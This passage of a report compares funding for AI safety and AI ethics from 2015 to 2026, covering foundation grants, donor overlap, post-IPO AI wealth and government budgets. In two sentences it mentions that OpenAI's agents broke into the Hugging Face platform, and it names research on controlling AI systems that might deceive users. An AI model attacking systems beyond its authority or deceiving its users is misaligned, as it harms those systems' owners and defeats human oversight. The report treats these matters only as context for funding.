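The word "safety" can also mislead, because governments and companies use it for much more than catastrophic risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute studied bias in its early work, before the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers AI's effects on children, defences against biological threats, and "AI model safety". By the definitions used here, that includes both AI ethics, such as preventing a chatbot from harming a teenager, and AI safety, such as preparing for an AI-enabled pandemic.

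Some relevant programmes don't use the word "safety". Two American government agencies run AI Forge, which funds university research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems. Counting every programme with "safety" in its title would miss AI Forge and include work on child protection.

### How large a difference has to be

Before comparing the fields, we should put their figures on the same basis. That means comparing payments with payments, spreading long grants over their full term, and removing money that one grantmaker passed to another. We can then test a lead for AI safety by giving every doubtful grant to AI ethics. The lead is secure only if

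*clear safety money > clear ethics money + mixed grants + ethics money missing from the records*

Suppose the records show $100 million for safety, $30 million for ethics and $20 million in mixed grants. Even if all the mixed grants are counted as ethics, safety leads by $50 million, so more than $50 million in ethics money would have to be missing from the records for ethics to be ahead.

Nobody knows exactly how much is missing, so a rougher guide is also useful. If a safety total is a third too high and an ethics total misses half the money, two equally funded fields will appear to differ by a factor of about 2.7. Differences in counting could therefore easily produce a gap of less than threefold. Even the widest and narrowest counts of fairness money in Tallinn's round differed only eightfold, so a tenfold gap is probably real unless it depends on one or two grants like CSET's. If the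 gap is between threefold and tenfold, the largest grants need a closer look.

A rise or fall in funding of less than about a quarter means little unless the figures come from the same source and use the same categories, because Coefficient's total for a single year can vary by that much. A doubling in consistent figures is too large for classification to explain, but one long grant could still cause it, so a rise that continues for several years is more convincing.

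Field-wide totals are too imprecise to reveal small losses. If AI safety gained $100 million and AI ethics lost $5 million as a result, the loss would be smaller than the errors in those totals, and only the records of individual foundations could show it.

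## Philanthropic money, 2015 to 2026

In publicly recorded grants, philanthropists have given AI safety several times as much as AI ethics. Most of the money for each field came from donors who gave little or nothing to the other, so large transfers of money between the fields are unlikely. The size of the gap is less certain, because foundations file many ethics grants under headings such as democracy or journalism.

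The table below classifies each grant by its funder's stated purpose and counts it in the year it was awarded. It leaves out grants for using AI in medicine, education or charity work, as well as companies' research budgets. Pledges have their own column. A dash means that no comparable figure exists, though grants may have been made.

| Period | AI safety awards | AI ethics awards | AI ethics pledges |
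|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Musk, $10 million (2015); whole field, about $9 million (2017) | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, $26 million (2017–2022) | – |
| 2019–2021 | Donors in effective altruism, about $40 million (2019) | Ford and MacArthur to three groups, $3.5 million | – |
| 2022 | Three large funders, about $112 million | – | – |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $13 million (first round) | Ford and MacArthur to the same groups, $3.3 million | Ten foundations, over $200 million; Knight, $30 million |
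| 2024 | Open Philanthropy, $168 million | – | – |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, $351 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $28 million | MacArthur to DAIR, $0.8 million | Humanity AI, $500 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, over $1 billion (expected) | Humanity AI's pooled fund, $8 million | – |

The three ethics groups are the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, which works on racial justice in technology. The safety figure for 2022 is the sum of $73 million from Open Philanthropy, about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund and $7 million from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some entries are rough. The 2019 estimate, for example, can't include all of the $55 million that Open Philanthropy awarded CSET that January.

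Safety awards up to 2023 total about $400 million. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's share at $330 million, and the rest came from Musk, Tallinn and the FTX Future Fund. Traceable ethics awards total about $35 million: the $26 million initiative, $6.8 million from Ford and MacArthur, and $1.7 million that other foundations gave DAIR at its launch.

That is a ratio of more than eleven to one. But the safety total probably includes $94 million for CSET, whose work is only partly about safety, and $30 million for OpenAI, which was building the technology. Without those grants, and with Knight's $30 million counted as ethics money, the ratio falls to about four to one. Counting the AI work within all foundations' democracy and civil rights grants would lower it further.

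The gap in 2026 is also hard to measure. If the Humanity AI foundations spend their $500 million evenly, at $100 million a year, and the 2023 pledge supplies another $100 million, ethics would receive $200 million in 2026, compared with more than $1 billion from Coefficient alone. But Coefficient's total includes multi-year grants, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, so safety groups can spend well below that total in 2026. The ethics estimate also depends on every pledge arriving on time.

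### How AI safety found its donors

AI safety had ties to AI companies from its early years. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than people. According to Campos and Schiff, its staff turned to the dangers in 2005, after realising that such a machine could wipe out humanity. A small group of private donors sustained the field. MIRI's largest donor, the technology investor Peter Thiel, became the first investor in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

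Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was much larger than the field was used to. In the same year Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The table leaves out this commitment because OpenAI's founders talked about safety but meant to build artificial general intelligence. A donor who wanted only to prevent a catastrophe had cheaper ways to do it.

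Open Philanthropy began its AI programme in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky and soon became the field's main funder. Campos and Schiff describe power shifting at about this time from MIRI's circle towards people in effective altruism. The newcomers were less pessimistic about the technical problems and expected AI to improve gradually, so they saw more value in research on existing systems. That brought them closer to the companies that owned the best systems.

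A field with few researchers couldn't absorb much money, so Open Philanthropy paid to train more. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project at Stanford meant to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Now called MATS, it trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

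Open Philanthropy's most disputed AI grant was the $30 million for OpenAI. Critics within AI safety say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from other donors, and that the grant may have bought some influence over how much the company cared about safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant. The distraction claim also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people could not agree on that even for a single grant between a donor and a recipient they knew.

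### Who paid for AI ethics

Most of the money for AI ethics came from foundations with broad programmes on rights, democracy and justice. One of the first large projects was the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists its backers as the Knight and Hewlett foundations, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Luminate, part of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The initiative had $26 million over about six years, or a little over $4 million a year.

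Timnit Gebru launched DAIR in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. By July 2023, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla. Both women's research had helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from face recognition in 2020, so they were among the best-known people in the field.

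Grants for AI safety are much larger. Coefficient Giving reports that two of its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their users. One year of that grant is about five times what Ford and MacArthur together gave the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People from 2019 to 2023.

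The Chronicle of Philanthropy also found that technology billionaires tended to fund AI's benefits, while foundations without technology fortunes tended to fund work on its harms. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for example, had committed $125 million to AI research and another $148 million to help young scientists use AI. Safety's main donors were exceptions, since Musk, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz made their money in technology but feared what AI might do. If rich technologists had never heard of extinction risk, some might have funded drug discovery or AI tutors, but there is little reason to think they would have funded Gebru.

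The largest ethics commitments are pledges. The ten foundations that promised more than $200 million in November 2023 gave no timetable. Humanity AI still describes itself as a five-year, $500 million programme and names all ten founding partners, so the pledge stands. It has not published how much its partners have paid in total.

At an even pace, Humanity AI's partners would have given about $100 million by October 2026, a year after the launch. The visible total is $28 million at most, counting the pooled fund's $8 million in awards, the $10 million open call that closed on 21 October and MacArthur's $10 million in aligned grants. Other partners may be giving more through their own programmes without using the Humanity AI label.

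Some of the $500 million will also go to work unlike Gebru's or Buolamwini's. The open call covers education; work and the economy; and the humanities, arts and culture. A project that helps teachers decide how their school uses AI could qualify, and so could one that protects illustrators from having their style copied. Both count as AI ethics under this report's definition because they concern harms from AI in use. But a group that tests welfare software for racial bias might benefit less than one would expect from the $500 million total.

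### How far the donors overlap

No large funder has spent heavily on both fields. The main safety donors have been Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient, followed by Tallinn, Musk, Sam Bankman-Fried and a few people who grew rich from cryptocurrency. Two of this last group gave MIRI nearly $20 million in 2021. None of these safety donors appears among the backers of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or Humanity AI.

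Safety and ethics funding overlap slightly. Hewlett supported both the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and CSET. Packard is a founding partner of Humanity AI and has given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Tallinn's fund added a Fairness Track in 2025, though the track's evaluators recommended $1.8 million, about 5 percent of that year's round.

Coefficient has also moved closer to AI ethics. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Coefficient wanted research and policy work on AI's risks and benefits rather than new medical software, and expected to give $10 million to $30 million. Some of that money could pay for work on discrimination or on who gets left out when a health ministry adopts AI.

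Even $30 million would be less than 3 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but more than the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative received in total. A modest change of interest among safety's donors could therefore matter a great deal to AI ethics. But if Ford or MacArthur moved its entire support for DAIR to AI safety, safety's funding would barely increase.

These lists support the view that the two fields draw on separate pools of money, at least among large donors. They are weaker evidence about small donors, whose gifts rarely appear in public records. A software engineer who gives $500 a year to a group in one field may well regard a group in the other as a substitute.

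### Did safety money come out of ethics budgets?

No funder in this record announced that it was cutting AI ethics funding to pay for AI safety. But foundations seldom explain grants they don't make, so a better check is to compare what a funder gave the same group before and after extinction risk became front-page news in 2023.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
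| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years ($114,000 a year) | $1.33 million over three years ($443,000 a year) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over three years ($333,000 a year) | $1.10 million over two years ($550,000 a year) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years ($100,000 a year) | $0.35 million over two years ($175,000 a year) |

The yearly rate rose in all three cases, by 65 to nearly 300 percent. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The Algorithmic Justice League's older grant still had about three years left, so the new money added to it.

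This is good evidence against the most alarming version of the distraction claim, in which ethics groups lose their existing support. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on these grants before the alarm could influence it. ChatGPT had also given every funder of work on AI a reason to spend more, and Ford might have given DAIR much more if its programme officers had not been paying attention to extinction risk that spring. The three groups were also unusually prominent, and a small organisation without a famous founder, such as one that audits welfare software, could have fared worse.

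Packard's $150,000 for the safety dialogues in 2026 comes closest to a transfer from AI ethics to AI safety, because Packard's rights and governance programme might otherwise have spent the money on work against discrimination. Even if AI ethics would have received all of it, the amount is less than the $170,000 that Tallinn's fund recommended for a fairness laboratory at Cornell a year earlier.

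Coefficient faces direct trade-offs between causes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the Coefficient Giving letter that it still makes "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Its other funds work on causes such as global health, farm animals, housing and economic growth. When one of those decisions gives more money to AI safety, that money would probably otherwise have gone to work such as malaria prevention or hen welfare, rather than to AI ethics work such as audits of hiring software.

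Even those causes have mostly grown. Coefficient's total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and nearly every fund had a bigger budget for 2026. Its technical AI safety team more than tripled its grants that year, from $46 million to $157 million. If those grants had stayed at $46 million, the other funds might have grown faster, but it isn't clear that any of the money would have gone to AI ethics.

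In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff wanted to spend time creating new organisations. But Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, and then expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It says it is hurrying mainly because powerful AI seems likely to arrive sooner and because a wave of new donors may be coming. It wants safety groups to be big enough to use the new donors' money well when it arrives.

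AI safety may now be short mainly of people who can choose grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 exist worldwide. Once they direct $1 billion a year, each will be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. A donor with more safety money than good proposals might consider neighbouring work, including AI ethics, or might wait. Coefficient says it will keep turning down many good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on the biggest ones.

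Safety funding could still harm AI ethics by drawing away its researchers. Coefficient encourages the groups it supports to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, and few ethics groups could match them. But safety's recruits seem to come mainly from elsewhere. The Stanford project that became MATS was designed for software engineers, and Coefficient says its own hiring competes with AI companies that pay millions of dollars a year. AI ethics is most likely to lose graduate students who care about both biased software and deceptive models, and grant databases don't record which field they choose.

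### What followed the collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, nearly 30 percent of what the three large funders awarded that year. Its grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit laboratory building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for a mathematician at Cornell to work on alignment theory. AI safety lost a major funder when FTX went bankrupt, and many recipients of later grants had to give money back.

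Other safety donors replaced some of the FTX money. Tallinn's fund gave AI safety about $13 million in its first round of 2023, almost twice as much as in the whole of 2022. He was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with a $5 million first round. Together, the increase at his fund and the new programme came to about $11 million, or a third of what FTX had provided. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because AI was improving quickly.

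On the fixed-pool view, donors who fund both fields would pay for such a rescue by cutting AI ethics. Neither Tallinn nor Open Philanthropy had a sizeable ethics programme to cut in 2023, so the money for the rescue came from other safety projects and other causes.

AI ethics received more money after FTX collapsed, but much of the apparent gain was renewal of earlier grants. Ford and MacArthur awarded $3.1 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People in 2021, mostly in grants lasting two or three years. They made no new awards to these groups in 2022, then awarded them $3.3 million in 2023. The rest of the gain has better explanations than FTX's collapse, since neither foundation had been giving to the safety groups that Bankman-Fried supported.

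The growing-pool view predicts that ethics money should have slowed after FTX collapsed, because safety groups had less to spend on warning the public. But the warnings became much more prominent within months. Hinton's resignation and the 2023 letters cost very little, and ChatGPT's success brought them a larger audience than any grant could have. The collapse is therefore a poor test of whether alarm brings money to ethics, but it is better evidence that the two fields weren't drawing on the same donors.

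### The new wealth of 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing could provide far more philanthropic money than everything in the table. Most of the figures that follow are promises, estimates or shares that nobody can sell yet, and they cover giving to all charitable causes.

| Source | Headline value | Intended for | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Undecided | Not binding |
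| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | Undecided | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees and the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Charities the employees choose | Mostly locked until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Nearly $200 million paid, across all programmes |
| New giving from AI wealth, as estimated by Berger | $40 billion a year | All causes | A projection |

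The founders' pledge shows that a pledge's dollar value, on its own, is a poor measure of giving. In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private price to value the founders' stock at about $99 billion, and the pledge at nearly $80 billion. At the offer price less than a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion, about 40 percent more, although nobody had given anything away. Anthropic's filing with the stock market regulator calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports, and the founders haven't settled on recipients, amounts or dates.

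The Public Benefit Fund is more certain than the pledge because it has already received its shares, but it may not do much for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that research on safety and interpretability will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. The fund is for work that doesn't fit there. Anthropic suggests large donations to traditional charities or direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

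Canelakes lists Anthropic's existing commitments as $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, the first of which included a food bank and a winter shelter. None of this $400 million is mainly for AI safety. In 2026 Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, but that is political spending rather than charity.

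The $200 million for jobs can be counted as ethics money, because job losses are a harm from AI systems in use and Humanity AI includes work and the economy among its themes. By that count, one of the largest commitments to AI ethics comes from Anthropic, a company founded by people whose main fear was catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety and ethics money form two hostile camps. Many AI ethics researchers would reject that classification. They might say that a company paying to study the damage its own products do isn't holding anyone to account. A grant from Anthropic may well support research on different questions than a grant from Ford would.

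Employees could spread their money just as widely. Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who called the listing a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Pollard also reports that at least one founder will soon give to a government savings programme for American children. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger around AI may make these donors move faster.

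The OpenAI Foundation's giving is just as mixed. Besides its work on diseases and AI resilience, it has run two rounds of a $50 million fund for local charities. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists the second round's 163 recipients, which include a legal aid office that is testing AI for client intake and a jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable. The average grant is about $307,000, similar to what Ford gave AI for the People in 2021. Almost none of this money goes to research or advocacy on AI's harms, although one recipient, a New York tenants' group that helps renters fight eviction, might share some aims with AI ethics.

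Berger's estimate of $40 billion a year, which he gave in an interview with the news site Semafor, is the broadest of these figures. He compared it to adding four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the estimate is a projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe separately calculated a minimum of $37 billion a year in intended giving, a figure Pollard cites. The two estimates are close, but both start from the valuations of the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

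Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so another $40 billion a year would raise the total by about 6 percent. Even a small share of that $40 billion would greatly increase funding for either field. If 5 percent went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. A share of 0.25 percent would match Humanity AI's planned spending of $100 million a year.

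### Money that depends on AI shares

AI safety increasingly depends on the value of the companies it studies. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' gifts and Anthropic's match all consist of shares, so each one-dollar change in the share price changes their combined value by about $1.6 billion, more than three times Humanity AI's five-year budget. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That drop reduced the paper value of this future charity by about $39 billion, almost a full year of the giving that Berger expects.

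Coefficient's main donors have a similar connection. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit. The rest of their wealth comes largely from Facebook and other technology shares. A crash in AI stocks would reduce gifts from Anthropic's employees, and probably also what Moskovitz and Tuna could give. When AI safety lost one donor in 2022, others could step in, but a crash might affect most of its donors at once.

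Stan is more concerned about independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient for funding, to help investigate. If safety's next donors hold AI shares, a researcher who finds a frightening flaw in a leading model could lower the value of the shares that fund her salary. Similarly, a successful campaign to pause AI development would badly hurt Anthropic's share price, leaving less money for the charities that expect donations from its employees.

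None of this shows that donors have discouraged unwelcome findings. Redwood investigated OpenAI, and Coefficient's staff then recommended a much bigger grant. A donor who sincerely fears extinction may also accept a loss on her shares to prevent it. But safety groups would be in a stronger position if some of their money came from people with nothing invested in AI.

A fall in AI shares would probably hurt AI ethics less than AI safety, because the oldest supporters of ethics work, such as Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller, have endowments that began with cars, insurance and oil and now hold many kinds of investments. When AI shares rise, safety's donors get richer much faster than Ford does, so ethics gets a smaller proportion of the total even if no ethics group loses money.

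Some ethics groups would not want AI wealth even if it were offered. Gebru set up DAIR to do research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence", in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's words, and an institute founded for that reason could hardly rely on gifts of Anthropic stock. Recipients as well as donors can keep pools of money separate. If little of the new wealth of 2026 reaches AI ethics, part of the reason may be that the field's best-known organisations turned it down.

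## Government money for research and institutes

Governments fund both AI safety and AI ethics, sometimes through the same office, whereas the largest private donors have mostly supported one field or the other. If money for one field ever comes directly from the other's budget, a public agency is one of the most likely places for that to happen. Public money is also split far more evenly between the two fields than philanthropic money, at least in the United States.

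### American research programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, ran a programme with Amazon called Fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF alone selected the projects, choosing one group a year from 2020 to 2022. It expected the 2022 group to receive up to $9.5 million.

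Taxpayers paid for only about half of the $20 million programme that NSF funded jointly with Amazon, so the total overstates the public contribution. The award budgets on NSF's website leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding them up understates the programme's size.

NSF opened a similar programme for AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers, and NSF announced awards of $10.9 million. If those awards included the whole gift, taxpayers paid the other $5.9 million.

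A gift like this could reduce NSF's funding for other research. If a division with a fixed budget adds $5.9 million of its own to a donor's $5 million, its other programmes get $5.9 million less. NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems helped run both the fairness and the safety programmes, so fairness research was an obvious candidate for a cut.

The timing suggests otherwise. The fairness programme had already chosen its last planned group of projects when NSF invited safety proposals. Then, in May 2023, NSF announced seven new AI institutes and listed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the co-funders. One was the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. TRAILS received $20 million over five years, as much as NSF and Amazon together had planned to spend on Fairness in AI. NSF might also have renewed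 the fairness programme if it had never taken up safety, but it clearly hadn't abandoned fairness.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which may include money from elsewhere in NIST.

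| American programme | Main field | Total | Public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI, 2020–2022 | Ethics | About $20 million | About $10 million |
| TRAILS, from 2023 | Ethics | $20 million | About $20 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from 2023 | Safety | $10.9 million | $5.9–10.9 million |
| AI Safety Institute and CAISI, 2024–2026 | Safety | $30 million | $30 million |

On these figures, taxpayers have put about $30 million into ethics and $36 million to $41 million into safety. That difference is too small to mean much, because the figures leave out ordinary NSF grants that both fields receive outside named programmes, and include some CAISI work, such as comparing American and foreign models, that has little to do with catastrophe. It is also much smaller than the gap in philanthropy, where recorded safety awards up to 2023 were more than eleven times the ethics awards.

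### Fixed budgets and new money

Congress normally funds NSF and NIST through one annual bill that also covers NASA, the FBI and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work. The Senate's version for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, totals $81.06 billion. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee describes balancing "competing priorities" with limited resources.

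If the bill's total cannot rise, the people who think the two fields compete for a fixed pool of money are right in principle. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. The extra $90 million would have to come from another agency in the bill, possibly the one that investigates biased hiring software.

But $90 million is about 0.1 percent of the bill. If every agency gave up the same proportion, one with a $400 million budget would lose about $440,000. Congress could also take the whole amount from NASA, which would get $24.9 billion under the Senate bill, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

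Displacement is more likely in a smaller budget. Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement for fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI. If NIST spent exactly $55 million, each dollar for CAISI, up to the $10 million limit, would leave a dollar less for its other AI research, including any work on measuring bias. But the $55 million was a minimum, so NIST could protect that research by spending less on something other than AI.

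President Trump's budget request for 2027 shows who might lose funding if CAISI grew. The figures below come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. Subtracting the proposed increase from CAISI's proposed 2027 total gives a 2026 budget of about $11 million, slightly more than FedScoop's figure.

| NIST work | 2026 | Request for 2027 | Change |
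|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $11 million | $27 million | +$16 million |
| Other AI work | About $45 million | $46 million | +$1 million |
| Quantum technology | $90 million | $62 million | −$28 million |
| Biotechnology | $57 million | $38 million | −$19 million |

Funding for NIST's other AI work would stay about level, while quantum technology and biotechnology together would lose $47 million. CAISI's increase could explain at most a third of that loss. The administration wanted to cut NIST's whole budget by more than half, so many of its programmes would have shrunk even if CAISI had received nothing.

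More money for CAISI isn't always more money for AI safety. About $5 million of the requested increase would pay for research and published evaluations of leading models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". Some of those evaluations might test for dangerous capabilities and others for political slant.

Congress can avoid this kind of trade-off by providing money outside the annual spending bill. In 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for use by AI systems. Taxpayers still paid for it, but NSF and NIST didn't have to give up anything under their own spending bill. A new safety institute could be funded in the same way without taking money from AI ethics.

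A law can also authorise money that Congress never provides. Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill. An earlier law authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, while the president asked for $4 billion. The Senate's spending bill would provide $8.8 billion and the House's $7 billion, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

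Support for CAISI has grown in both parties. Obernolte offered an amendment in June 2026 to raise its authorised funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody knew exactly how much the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte called the centre's work more urgent. Congress had not increased the centre's appropriation by late 2026. It was still negotiating, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

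### Britain and Canada

Britain put more money into AI safety than the United States did. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. In June it announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a research network led by the University of Southampton that works on making AI trustworthy and accountable.

The gap is about three to one, although the institute also studied bias in its early work. Both sums came from public science budgets, so ministers could have divided the £131 million differently. But the second announcement came two months after the first, so the new taskforce didn't stop them from funding responsible AI. They had probably planned the responsible AI network before the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news.

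The institute's £27 million Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, also has private backers. Their gifts let the project grow without taking an equal amount from other public research.

In April 2024 Canada announced a package of C$2.4 billion for AI that included both kinds of work:

| Canadian spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | C$2 billion |
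| Help for companies to develop and adopt AI | C$300 million |
| AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| Training for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | C$50 million |
| Enforcement of a proposed AI law | C$5.1 million |

Safety and ethics together received about 4 percent of the package, even if all the training and enforcement money counts as ethics. Officials could have doubled both with money from computing and still had almost C$1.9 billion left for computing. The proposed law, which would have covered biased AI systems among other harms, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so AI ethics lost a planned regulator for reasons unrelated to the safety institute.

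### The grants NSF cancelled in 2025

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it would no longer support research whose benefits were limited to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex. It then began to cancel grants it had already awarded, and it refused to consider appeals. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) listed diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation among the affected subjects.

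The policy created a problem for fairness research, because a study of whether hiring software discriminates against Black applicants has to compare applicants by race. NSF still allowed research on protected characteristics when they were "intrinsic to the research question" and the work matched its priorities, so a strict reading might have permitted such a study. In practice, researchers had to guess how officials would apply the policy.

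NSF cancelled more than 400 grants in the first wave, worth about $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Later counts differ because they include different things.

| Date of count | Cancelled NSF grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | 1,752 | $1.4 billion |
| 29 August 2025 | 1,552 still cancelled, 417 possibly restored | About $860 million unspent |
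| June 2026 | Not given | $762 million unspent |

The first row comes from NSF's own list, as summarised in COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. The other two come from Grant Witness, a volunteer project that combines official records with reports from researchers. Physics Today reported its August figures, and Scott (2026) gave the latest in *NSF grant data update*. The unspent money is a better measure of the loss, because a team that had already spent most of its grant lost only the remainder.

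The fall from $860 million to $762 million doesn't mean that NSF restored $98 million, because Grant Witness changed its method in June 2026 and now uses each grant's unspent balance from when NSF first disrupted it. Courts did restore some grants, including many at the University of California after an injunction in June 2025. But *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reported that in April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the university's Berkeley campus, two of which a court had already restored. Such suspensions don't appear in public grant records.

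### How much AI fairness work was lost

Nobody seems to have published a total for AI fairness. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, breaks the May 2025 list down by NSF directorate. Education lost 839 grants worth $888 million, and the social sciences lost 320 worth $91 million. The remaining 590 or so lost grants, worth roughly $420 million, covered everything else, from computer science to geology. The AI fairness grants can be only some of those, plus an unknown number of the education and social science grants.

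The grants NSF cancelled include two that supported GenderMag, a method for finding features of software that work less well for women. NSF had approved the project's latest annual report only weeks before it withdrew the money, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). NSF also cancelled funding for a researcher studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information, as IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported. That isn't quite the same as reducing bias in AI.

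Several other grants were for teaching people about AI. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost one she had thought was "totally safe". She suspected the word "misinformation" in its summary was to blame, according to Miller and Zimmer's *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*. Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania lost a grant for an AI literacy curriculum on 26 April, three days after President Trump signed an order promoting AI education, according to The Hechinger Report.

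Searching grant summaries for suspicious words wouldn't give a reliable total either. Grant Witness warns that "bias" has several meanings in scientific writing. In machine learning, it can be a term in an equation. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* lists a cancelled medical grant that described the "diversity" of immune cells, though the reason for its cancellation is unclear. To measure the loss to AI fairness, someone would have to read the summaries of all the cancelled grants and add up the unspent money from those on that subject.

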